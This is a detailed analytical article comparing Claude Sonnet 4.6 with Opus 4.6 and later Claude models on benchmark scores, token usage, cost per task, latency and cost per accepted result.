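Epoch AI also lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 53% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80% for Opus 4.6, but this gap is probably misleading. Anthropic measured only 65.4% for Opus, so the 80% probably came from a different harness, and Sonnet may not have been tested with that harness.

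### What voters preferred

On Arena, a public website, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. In one early ranking, Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1546 from about 2,800 votes and Sonnet 4.6 had 1518 from about 2,700, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. The Elo formula implies that Opus 4.6 would win 54% of contests between them, or between 51% and 57% given the margins. Opus 4.5, with thinking on, had 1486, so Sonnet 4.6 was roughly halfway between the two Opus models.

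This is almost exactly the reverse of the GDPval-AA result at launch, where the formula gave Sonnet 54%. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, usually without checking every claim, while the GDPval-AA judge compares finished files. With differences this small, a change in order is not surprising.

Arena also ranks models that search the web before answering. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Claims #1 Spot in Search Arena with 1255 Score* puts Sonnet 4.6 seventh in that ranking with 1203, 52 points behind Opus. That gap gives Opus an expected win rate of 57% against Sonnet. AIgazine is a secondary source, but Anthropic's BrowseComp results also show a larger lead for Opus in web search.

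### A test made after both models

If Anthropic had tuned Sonnet 4.6 to the well-known tests, Sonnet should fall further behind Opus 4.6 on new ones. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a check because it came out in May, three months after both models.

JobBench is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like an AI to take over. The resulting 130 tasks cover 35 occupations, and the models' scores come from the harder half. Each task comes with several files, which may contradict one another. In one task, a reporter needs to compare water-quality data from different years with federal guidance, find where the readings exceeded the limits and identify the communities most at risk. JobBench's files are messier than GDPval's, which makes its tasks closer to real office work.

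Each task has a set of weighted rubrics, each a chain of yes-or-no checks. The model earns a rubric's weight only if it passes every check, so a correct figure reached by a wrong method earns nothing. The task score is the weight earned divided by the total weight. The AI model Grok 4.1 Fast did the grading, and its scores came within 0.7 points of those from a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

Li and colleagues ran both 4.6 models in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, at the highest effort supported by default. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers.

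| Harness | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32.3 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| OpenClaw | 28.0 | 30.6 | 36.6 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tied in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.7 there, so Sonnet 4.6 closed 102% of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as it did in Claude Code, but Sonnet 4.6 scored more than six points lower. Sonnet 4.6 was ahead of Opus 4.5 in both.

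Li and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these scores, which are averages over only 65 tasks. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, each average would have a standard error of about three, and chance could account for a good part of the OpenClaw gap. Sonnet 4.6 may also adapt less well to other software because Anthropic trained it with Claude Code in mind. Opus 4.5 also did worse in OpenClaw, by about four points, so the unusual result may be that Opus 4.6 held steady. A company that plans to run Sonnet in its own harness should test it there before relying on scores from Claude Code.

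Some differences between occupations appeared in both harnesses, but they are weak evidence because each occupation had only about two tasks. Opus 4.6 led in office administration and in computing and mathematics. Sonnet 4.6 led in the arts category, by 12 points in Claude Code and four in OpenClaw.

JobBench therefore gives no clear sign that tuning explains how close Sonnet came to Opus. Sonnet scored higher than Opus on the March 2026 mathematical olympiad, the only other test here that is newer than both models, though the grading may have differed.

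### No time horizon for Sonnet 4.6

METR, a research nonprofit, times human experts on a set of software tasks to measure how long each task is. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12.0 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. There is no matching figure for Sonnet 4.6, which does not appear in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The log runs to May 2026 and includes Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Sonnet 4.6 was less pressing because Anthropic had already judged it generally below Opus 4.6.

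Measuring Sonnet's horizon might not have settled much. Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 4.9 hours, less than half that of Opus 4.6, yet its interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours overlaps with Opus 4.6's. If Sonnet were as close to Opus 4.6 on this measure as it was on other tests, the two would have been very hard to tell apart.

METR has also revised its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, which it first reported as about 14.5 hours. Correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered the estimate by about 17%, with no new attempts at any task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the correction's effect on recent models at up to 20%.

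### Why one model has several scores

Sonnet 4.6's rating on GDPval-AA rose from 1633 at launch to 1676 by 29 April, according to an archived copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The model had not improved, and other Claude models' ratings also rose, by different amounts.

| Model and setting | Early rating | 29 April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking on, max effort | 1633 | 1676 | +43 |
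| Opus 4.6, thinking on, max effort | 1606 | 1619 | +13 |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking off, high effort | 1553 | 1591 | +38 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off, high effort | 1579 | 1594 | +15 |
| Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | 1276 | 1324 | +48 |

Sonnet 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.5 fell only slightly, from 357 points to 352. Sonnet 4.6 gained 30 points against Opus 4.6 with thinking on and 23 with thinking off.

While this version of the index was in use, Artificial Analysis made two changes to the test that could explain the shift. It replaced the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it revised the test to better handle rare failures of the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the model works. The new judge may have rated Sonnet's files higher, or the failures may have affected Sonnet more often. New opponents may also have contributed.

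In June, Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that 1000 represented the work of human experts, and raised the limit on each task from 100 turns to 250. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1777 in April and 1531 on the new scale. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 on the new scale, which is not directly comparable with Sonnet 4.6's 1676 on the old one. In September the company changed the reference point again.

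The index has changed just as much. In January 2026, a harder selection of tests lowered the top score from 73 to about 50. The June revision dropped IFBench, which no longer separated the leading models, and replaced the nearly solved telecom test with τ³-Banking.

In this newer test, the model answers a bank's customers using a collection of 698 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that an average task needs information from 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. The best model passed 25.5% of the tasks when Sierra released the test in early March. Even the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, from a much later model, is 51.3%. A model's index score could therefore fall sharply in June because the customer-service tasks had become harder.

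In October, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index. It was one of the two tests on which Sonnet 4.6 had beaten Opus 4.6. The scores of 51 and 53 are from version 4.0, so readers can learn little about the models by comparing either with a score from a later version.

MCP-Atlas has the same problem. Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% at launch, but later tables list it at 69.5%. The model was the same, so the extra eight points most likely come from a change in the test, its grading or the settings. Comparing the later figure with Opus 4.6's launch score of 59.5% would inflate Sonnet's lead from 1.8 points to 10.

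## What did the same work actually cost on each model?

In most of the runs for which outside testers published costs, Sonnet 4.6 cost between 16% less and 7% more than Opus 4.6. Its list price was 40% lower, but it used more tokens, which offset most or all of the discount. The exception was a long business simulation, where Sonnet 4.6 cost 61% less. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, which had the same list price, it cost anywhere from slightly less to several times as much.

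SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip and AI industries, argues that customers should compare models by cost per task rather than cost per token. Which of these two models is cheaper depends on which measure is used.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose Opus 4.6 finishes a job with I million input tokens and O million output tokens, and Sonnet 4.6 needs r times as many of each. In dollars, the two bills are:

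Opus 4.6: 5I + 25O

Sonnet 4.6: r × (3I + 15O) = 0.6r × (5I + 25O)

Sonnet is cheaper when 0.6r is less than 1, so r must be below 5/3, or about 1.67. At r = 1, Sonnet saves the full 40%. At r = 1.5 it saves 10%, and at r = 2 it costs 20% more than Opus.

This assumes that both models use input and output in the same proportion. When they don't, the ratio still works if each output token is counted as five input tokens, because Anthropic charges five times as much for output on both models. The earlier example request, with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, costs $0.75 on Opus. Sonnet would cost $0.60 if it used twice as many output tokens, or $0.75 if it used twice as many input tokens instead. Agents often do use more input, because every extra step sends the conversation back to the model. Caching offsets much of this cost, since a reused input token is billed at a tenth of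 the price of a new one.

### GDPval-AA and the Intelligence Index

On GDPval-AA, the test of office work on which Sonnet 4.6 tied with Opus 4.6, Sonnet used enough extra tokens to outweigh its lower price per token. Artificial Analysis counted 280 million tokens for Sonnet 4.6 over the 220 tasks, 160 million for Opus 4.6 and 58 million for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 used 1.75 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so its run should have cost about 5% more. Artificial Analysis found that it did cost slightly more.

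Twelve days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) had called Opus 4.6 the most expensive model the company had tested on GDPval-AA. It used 30 to 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5, which puts Opus 4.5 at roughly 100 to 123 million tokens. A customer who switched from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 to save money, but left the effort at max, would therefore have paid roughly 40 to 70% more for the same tasks, though the files would have been much better.

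Against Sonnet 4.5, the increase was larger still. Sonnet 4.6 used nearly five times as many tokens at the same price per token.

Across the full Intelligence Index, which combines GDPval-AA with nine other tests, Sonnet 4.6 stayed below the break-even point. Artificial Analysis published the number of output tokens and the total cost for each run. The middle columns of the table show the output cost, calculated at list price, and the remainder, which should be nearly all input cost.

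| Model | Output tokens | Cost of output | Remainder | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | 25 million | $375 | $358 | $733 |
| Sonnet 4.6, max effort | 74 million | $1,110 | $978 | $2,088 |
| Opus 4.6, max effort | 58 million | $1,450 | $1,036 | $2,486 |

Sonnet 4.6 cost 16% less than Opus 4.6 and nearly three times as much as Sonnet 4.5. It produced 28% more output than Opus, which alone would have left a saving of 23% at Sonnet's lower token prices. The saving was smaller because Sonnet 4.6 also read more input. Subtracting the cost of output from each model's total implies that Sonnet 4.6 read about 326 million tokens, 57% more than Opus's roughly 207 million.

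Sonnet 4.6 wrote 47 million of its 74 million output tokens on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At list price, those tokens cost $705, a third of the total bill. The index total is therefore a poor guide to what a company would pay for work such as spreadsheets and bug fixes.

### Two statements a day apart

Artificial Analysis wrote on 17 February that Sonnet 4.6 cost slightly more than Opus 4.6, but wrote the next day that Sonnet's token use left it "only slightly cheaper than Opus".

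The earlier statement covers GDPval-AA alone, with thinking on or off. The later one appeared with the results for the whole index, where Sonnet was 16% cheaper, but in a paragraph about agentic tasks that cites GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench Hard. If it refers only to those two tests, Sonnet must have saved enough on Terminal-Bench Hard to make up for its higher cost on GDPval-AA. That is hard to believe, since GDPval-AA accounted for roughly 70% of the tokens Sonnet used on the index. More likely, Artificial Analysis meant the index total. In that case both statements are correct, and the entire $398 saving came from the nine tests other than GDPval-AA.

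Neither day's figures included Anthropic's discount for cached input. The discount is the same for both models, but it can still change which one is cheaper because it lowers the cost of input and not of output. If each model had read nine tenths of its index input from the cache, with the storage charge applied to the rest, Sonnet's bill would have fallen to about $1,320 and Opus's to about $1,670. Sonnet's saving over Opus would have grown from 16% to 21%. On GDPval-AA, where the two bills were nearly equal, caching could well have made Sonnet cheaper.

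### Programming runs with caching counted

Two outside testers published costs per problem that do reflect caching, and they disagree about which model was cheaper.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ran the 500 Python problems in a deliberately minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. It used each provider's default settings, except for a higher output limit. SWE-rebench is a leaderboard that collects new problems every month so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. Its February 2026 set had 57 problems from 46 software projects, and each model tried every problem five times.

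| Test and model | Solved | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 1.36 million | $0.81 |
| Vals AI, Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 2.22 million | $1.30 |
| Vals AI, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 1.20 million | $1.22 |
| SWE-rebench, Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 2.41 million | $1.18 |
| SWE-rebench, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 2.09 million | $1.02 |
| SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 1.30 million | $1.12 |

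In Vals AI's runs, Sonnet 4.6 used 1.85 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, cost 7% more, and solved slightly fewer problems. On SWE-rebench, Sonnet used 1.61 times as many tokens, just under the point where the two would cost the same, and cost 9% less.

Under the break-even rule, Sonnet would have saved only 3% on SWE-rebench. It saved more because most of the extra tokens it used were text it had already read, which was cached and billed at a tenth of the price. Sonnet took 95.3% of its tokens from the cache and Opus 92.9%, which left about 98,000 uncached tokens for Sonnet and 92,000 for Opus.

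Whether Sonnet 4.6 cost more than Sonnet 4.5 depended on the set-up. It was 14% cheaper on SWE-rebench but 60% more expensive in Vals AI's runs. The difference may come from thinking. SWE-rebench noted in an earlier month that it ran Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mode, and if it ran Sonnet 4.6 the same way, neither model would have spent much on long reasoning.

### A year of running a vending machine

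Sonnet's most favourable result is on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The score is the money in the bank at the end.

Anthropic reports that at max effort, Sonnet 4.6 finished with $7,204 and Opus 4.6 with $8,018. An average run cost $265 on Sonnet and $682 on Opus, so Sonnet reached 90% of Opus's final balance for 39% of the cost. Sonnet's price per token was 60% of Opus's, so it must have used about 35% fewer tokens, with output tokens weighted for their higher price.

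Sonnet tended to use more tokens than Opus, but not on this task, and Anthropic gives no reason for the reversal. The task is far longer than a bug fix or a slide deck, with thousands of decisions, and Opus may have reasoned through more of them. Sonnet may also have stopped checking sooner.

If the simulated dollars were real, the owner would have ended up with more money using Opus, even though it cost more to run. After subtracting the cost of the model, the balance would be $7,335 with Opus and $6,939 with Sonnet, because the extra $417 spent on Opus brought in an additional $813. In a business half the size, Opus's advantage before model costs would be about $407, so Sonnet would come out ahead if the models cost just as much to run.

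### What lower effort saves

All of the GDPval-AA, index and vending costs above are for max effort. Tabbit's summary of Anthropic's documentation recommends that setting for Sonnet 4.6 only when a customer's own tests show a benefit. According to AWS's guide *Adaptive thinking*, Claude always thinks before answering at high effort. At medium it thinks moderately and may skip thinking on very simple questions, and at low it thinks as little as possible.

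Even at max effort, Sonnet 4.6 reasons only briefly on some questions. Anthropic measured its reasoning on 100 English multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, an academic test that was fairly easy for the model. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 246 thinking tokens per question, compared with 191 for Opus 4.6 and 437 for Sonnet 4.5. Its large totals came from hard questions and long agentic tasks, so a customer with simple requests would have gained little by lowering the effort.

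On hard tasks, raising Sonnet's effort from high to max often helped very little. Its vending balance rose by 9% and its Finance Agent score by about two points, but its scores on ARC-AGI-2 and OpenRCA fell slightly.

Turning thinking off appears to lower both models' Intelligence Index scores by about seven points. Price Per Token, a site that collects model prices and scores, lists 44.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and 46.4 for Opus 4.6, apparently with thinking off, compared with 51 and 53 at max effort. Opus led by about two points either way. Sonnet 4.6 without thinking still scored about one point higher than Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, so a customer who was content with Sonnet 4.5 could probably have kept that quality without paying for long reasoning.

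The savings are easier to see for Opus. With thinking off, Opus 4.6 wrote 11 million output tokens on the index, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)*, which reproduces figures from Artificial Analysis. Its companion page, *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, gives 160 million at max effort. That is well above February's 58 million and probably reflects a later version of the index, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But even against the February count, switching off thinking removed about four fifths of the output.

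This gives Opus a way to compete with Sonnet on price. To match Sonnet's 40% discount, Opus has to use 40% fewer tokens than Sonnet. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus used 40% fewer output tokens at low effort than at max, but scored four points below Sonnet. If Sonnet used about as many output tokens as Opus did at max, its output would have cost about the same as Opus's at low effort. At medium effort, Opus scored two points above Sonnet, but on the same assumption its output would have cost about 28% more.

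The GDPval-AA results, by contrast, gave an office using high effort with thinking off no reason to prefer Sonnet. Sonnet's run again cost slightly more than Opus's, and its work was no better. The office could have saved money by switching to low effort, where Sonnet's work was still about as good as Opus 4.5's, but Artificial Analysis reported no matching result for Opus 4.6.

In two later models, raising the effort setting sharply increased the number of turns or the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5 took around six times as many turns on GDPval-AA at max effort as at low. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort for $1.68 a task, 71.7% at medium for $2.39 and 72.1% at high for $2.74. Going from low to medium added 9.5 points for 71 cents more per task, while going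 from medium to high added only 0.4 points for another 35 cents.

Anthropic gives similar advice for Opus 4.6. When it released the model, it warned that Opus 4.6 can overthink simple tasks, which adds cost and delay, and suggested lowering the effort from high to medium when that happens.

### Time per task

Sonnet 4.6 was usually slower than Opus 4.6 at high settings, even though Sonnet is the smaller and cheaper line. In Vals AI's runs, Sonnet 4.6 took 8 minutes 32 seconds per problem, compared with 5 minutes 51 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 6 minutes 1 second for Sonnet 4.5.

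The cause is the number of tokens, not the speed. Artificial Analysis measured about 57 tokens per second for Sonnet 4.6 and about 50 for Opus 4.6. At those speeds, Sonnet finishes first only if it writes less than 1.14 times as many tokens as Opus, a much tighter limit than the 1.67 for cost. Speeds vary with the load on Anthropic's computers, so the limit does too.

The settings matter even more for the wait before an answer begins. At max effort, Sonnet took 70 seconds to start answering and Opus took 28. With thinking off, Sonnet took 1.3 seconds and Opus took 2.2, which made Sonnet the faster choice for a chat window or a customer service line.

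When Artificial Analysis began reporting time per task in June 2026, Sonnet 4.6 at max effort was the slowest of the leading models it compared, at 13.5 minutes. The newer Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.6.

If a programmer paid $60 an hour has to wait for the model, the difference of 2 minutes 41 seconds in Vals AI's runs costs $2.68, twice the cost of running either model on the problem. The wait costs nothing if the programmer does something else in the meantime or the agent works overnight.

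### Cost per accepted result

A failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, so the cost per successful task is more useful to a customer than the cost per task. Some testers now report it. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, for example, lists both figures.

If a model succeeds with probability p and the customer keeps trying until it does, the average number of attempts is 1/p. Someone also has to check each attempt to find out whether it worked. This gives:

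Expected cost per accepted result = cost per attempt / p + cost of one check / p

The table applies the formula to the programming runs, first assuming that checking is free, as with automated tests, and then assuming that each check takes a $60-an-hour programmer ten minutes.

| Model | Vals AI, free checks | Vals AI, $10 checks | SWE-rebench, free checks | SWE-rebench, $10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
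| Sonnet 4.5 | $1.16 | $15.44 | $1.97 | $18.63 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $1.68 | $14.60 | $1.68 | $18.15 |
| Opus 4.6 | $1.56 | $14.35 | $1.72 | $17.03 |

With free checks, the cheapest model was Sonnet 4.5 on one test and Sonnet 4.6 on the other. With $10 checks, Opus 4.6 was cheapest on both. On SWE-rebench, Opus becomes cheaper than Sonnet 4.6 once a check costs more than 30 cents, the price of 18 seconds of the programmer's time.

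The formula overstates how much retrying helps both models, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and some problems are beyond a model's ability. On SWE-rebench, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each solved 40 of the 57 problems at least once in five attempts and failed every attempt at the other 17. SWE-rebench concluded that Opus was ahead because it was more reliable on the same problems, not because it could solve more problems. On the 40 problems each could solve, Sonnet failed about 14% of its attempts and Opus about 7%.

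Many customers would not retry. If a programmer takes over after the first failure, Opus costs 10 cents more per problem than Sonnet but fails 4.6 percentage points less often. Opus is then cheaper overall if each failure costs more than $2.17, or about two minutes of the programmer's time.

Vals AI's results are little help in deciding how hard a problem should be before sending it to Opus instead of Sonnet. Opus solved 90% of the problems that would take a person under 15 minutes, and Sonnet solved 87%. On the 42 problems that would take one to four hours, Sonnet led by 50% to 43%. That is a difference of only three problems, so it may be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that Opus's advantage in programming was on the longest problems.

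The case for Sonnet is strongest on routine work where it uses no more tokens than Opus. Suppose a company wants contracts summarised, and each summary takes one request like the earlier example, which costs $0.45 on Sonnet and $0.75 on Opus. Suppose also that Opus gets 95% of the summaries right. The last column shows how often Sonnet has to succeed to match Opus's cost per accepted summary.

| Cost of checking one summary | Opus 4.6, cost per accepted summary | Success rate Sonnet 4.6 needs |
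|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.79 | 57% |
| $1 | $1.84 | 79% |
| $5 | $6.05 | 90% |
| $20 | $21.84 | 94% |

If checking is free, Sonnet can fail nearly half the time and still be the cheaper model. If a lawyer spends $20 worth of time checking each summary, Sonnet's success rate has to be within about 1.5 percentage points of Opus's for Sonnet to remain cheaper. And if Sonnet needs 1.67 times as many tokens to write the summary, the two models cost the same per summary, so Sonnet has to match Opus's 95% success rate.

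## Was it new for a Sonnet model to approach Opus, and did it last?

Two earlier Sonnet models had already overtaken the Opus model on sale at the time, at a fifth of its price. Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly short of Opus 4.6, at three fifths of its price. That near tie lasted 58 days, until Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have since come about as close to newer Opus models.

### When Sonnet was ahead

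Claude 3 Sonnet, the first of the line, already cost $3/$15 in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus cost $15/$75. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same lower price on 20 June 2024, and said it beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests while running twice as fast. In an internal test of fixing bugs in open-source programs or adding features to them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, thought it was probably the best model available from any company.

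That left customers little reason to pay for Opus. Anthropic had planned to release a Claude 3.5 Opus later in 2024, but its *Model deprecations* page, which lists current and retired models, does not include one. The next Opus listed is Opus 4, whose identifier is dated May 2025. Sonnet was therefore Anthropic's stronger line for about eleven months. In its announcement of Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had started the era of AI agents for many developers, but that the clearest gains had more recently come from Opus.

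Sonnet 4.5 also overtook an Opus model, though by less. When Opus 4.5 came out, Artificial Analysis scored it 11 points above Opus 4.1 and seven above Sonnet 4.5 on the Intelligence Index, which put Sonnet 4.5 four points ahead of Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 did not outperform the older model in every case; *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says it "often approached or outperformed" Opus 4.1.

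The table compares each of these Sonnet models with the newest Opus available when that Sonnet was released. Results in every row but the first are in points on the Intelligence Index. The index's tests changed over the period, so a point does not mean the same thing in every row.

| New Sonnet | Newest Opus | Age of that Opus | Sonnet's result | Sonnet's price as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
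| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 3 months | 26 percentage points ahead (internal coding test) | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | 8 weeks | 4 ahead | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 12 days | 2 behind | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | 5 weeks | 3 behind | 40% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | 6 days | 2 behind | 50% |

Sonnet 4.6 had a harder comparison than its predecessors because Opus 4.6 was so new. It was about one point ahead of Opus 4.5, which was 12 weeks old. That lead is still smaller than Sonnet 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1, so it is hard to call Sonnet 4.6 the larger step.

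Sonnet 4.6's price advantage was smaller because Anthropic cut Opus prices in November 2025. If Opus 4.6 had cost $15/$75, Artificial Analysis would have spent about $7,460 to run the index on it instead of $2,486. Sonnet 4.6, at $2,088, would have been 72% cheaper instead of 16%.

Opus 4.5's price per token was two thirds lower than Opus 4.1's, but customers saved less than that because Opus 4.5 used more tokens. It generated 48 million output tokens on the index, compared with 30 million for Opus 4.1. At list price, the output cost fell 47%, from $2,250 to $1,200.

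### "Narrower than ever"

Artificial Analysis based its "narrower than ever" judgement on both the Opus price cut and Sonnet 4.6's heavy token use. At the old Opus prices, Sonnet would have had to use five times as many tokens as Opus to cost the same, compared with 1.67 times for the 4.6 models.

Sonnet had arguably been in a weaker position just before. From November to February, Sonnet 4.5 was seven points behind Opus 4.5, also at three fifths of the per-token price. But it used about a third as many tokens on the index as Sonnet 4.6 did, so customers who accepted its lower quality could count on a lower bill. Choosing Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.6 meant only a small loss of quality, but often only a small saving too.

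Anthropic promoted Sonnet 4.6 by citing its unchanged price and early users' preference for it over Opus 4.5. Neither helps someone choose between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Early customers also reported needing fewer rounds of correction, which is more relevant because corrections take staff time that a token bill doesn't include. But those customers were comparing Sonnet 4.6 with previous models, and Opus 4.6 may have saved as much time or more.

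Artificial Analysis wrote, in the same article as its "narrower than ever" remark, that Sonnet 4.6 offered the better trade-off between price and performance for agentic tasks. The two statements are compatible because Sonnet could be the better buy for agents and still have lost most of the other uses where a much lower price had once made it the easy choice.

### Opus moves ahead again

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, judging by their earliest retirement dates, which it sets one year after release. It released no new Sonnet in that time, and the gap between Sonnet and Opus reopened.

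Sonnet 4.6 scored 51 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use when it was released. On that version, Opus 4.7 scored 57.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 61.4, according to the website All Things How, leads of about six and ten points. On the revised index from June, Sonnet 4.6 scored 47, Opus 4.7 scored 54 and Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Opus still led by seven and nine points, so the change of tests did not create the gap.

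Sonnet 4.6's tie with Opus in office work also ended with later Opus models. Opus 4.8 launched with a GDPval-AA rating of 1890, 137 points above Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1676, so Opus 4.8 would be expected to beat it 77% of the time and Opus 4.7 would be expected to beat it 61% of the time. Opus 4.8 used about 35% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.7 on the benchmark.

The newer Opus models kept the $5/$25 list price but cost more for the same text. Opus 4.7's new tokenizer divides text into about 30% more tokens. The Decoder cites a developer, Abhishek Ray, who measured an increase of 32.5% to 47%, and an analysis of more than 483 users' submissions that found 37.4% more tokens per request. With 30% more tokens, the earlier example request would cost about $0.98 on Opus 4.7, compared with $0.75 on Opus 4.6 and $0.45 on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's discount therefore grew from 40% to 54% for the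 same text.

### Sonnet 5

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and said it performed close to Opus 4.8 at lower prices. The company had made a similarly worded claim for Sonnet 4.6, but without naming a specific Opus model.

Sonnet 5 scored 53 on the index, three points below Opus 4.8. By the same formula, it closed (53 − 47) / (56 − 47), or 67%, of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 had closed 80% of the gap between its predecessor and Opus 4.6.

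Artificial Analysis also found a similar division of strengths. Sonnet 5 was just ahead of Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, but behind on tests of reasoning and knowledge. On the physics test CritPt it scored 17%, 14 points better than Sonnet 4.6 but still below Opus. Sonnet 5 was also weak at computer security, partly because Anthropic chose not to train it on security tasks. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, neither Sonnet 5 nor Sonnet 4.6 produced a working exploit, and Opus 4.8 did substantially better.

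At max effort, Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per index task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns on the two office tests. Artificial Analysis estimated that it cost $2.29 per task with $3/$15 pricing, around 15% more than Opus 4.8 and nearly twice as much as Sonnet 4.6.

Part of that increase comes from Sonnet 5's tokenizer, which produces "approximately 30% more tokens" than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text, according to Anthropic's developer notes, quoted by Willison. If Artificial Analysis counted tokens as Anthropic bills them, Sonnet 5 wrote only about 8% more text per task (1.4 / 1.3). The extra turns probably account for much of the rest of the cost, since each one sends the conversation back to the model.

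However, customers never had to pay $3/$15 for Sonnet 5. Anthropic launched it at an introductory $2/$10 and planned to raise the price on 1 September. On 10 August it made $2/$10 permanent, according to the changelog in its announcement. The table shows Sonnet 5's cost per task recalculated at that price, alongside The Decoder's figures for the other models.

| Model, max effort | Price per million tokens | Cost per index task |
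|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3/$15 | about $1.20 |
| Sonnet 5, at the planned price | $3/$15 | $2.29 |
| Sonnet 5, at the actual price | $2/$10 | about $1.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | about $1.97 |

At the price customers paid, Sonnet 5 was about 22% cheaper per task than Opus 4.8 and 27% more expensive than Sonnet 4.6. The saving over Opus is uncertain, because two weeks earlier Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task, which would reduce the saving to 14%.

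The Decoder accused Anthropic of raising prices without saying so. That seems too strong, since Anthropic published the tokenizer's effect in its developer notes, and the permanent discount later offset that effect on Sonnet 5. But a customer who looked only at the price list would have underestimated the bill for Sonnet 5 at max effort, and for Opus 4.7 at any setting.

Lower effort did not guarantee a lower bill either. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compared Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, both at their default reasoning level, in 150 runs of its GitHub Copilot programming assistant.

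| Work | Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software architecture, 60 runs each | Attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| | Followed established conventions | 90% | 78% |
| | Average cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Code upgrades, 15 runs each | Attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
| | Average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 on the median architecture run and 10 times as many on the code upgrades. The architecture figures are hard to reconcile, because 12 times the tokens at two thirds of the price per token should cost eight times as much, yet the average cost fell. Perhaps a few very expensive runs raised Sonnet 4.6's average, or most of Sonnet 5's extra tokens were cached and therefore cheaper. Token use also varied widely between runs. On one architecture task, Sonnet 5 used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million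 in another.

Its better result on code upgrades comes mostly from one mistake by Sonnet 4.6, which failed six of 15 runs. Five of those failures came from a single task, in which it installed version 1.22.1 of a software package when the user had asked for 1.22.0. Neither model completed the underlying configuration change in any of the upgrade tasks. Microsoft's test is small and was graded by an AI model, but it suggests that a model with a lower price per token can cost more in total.

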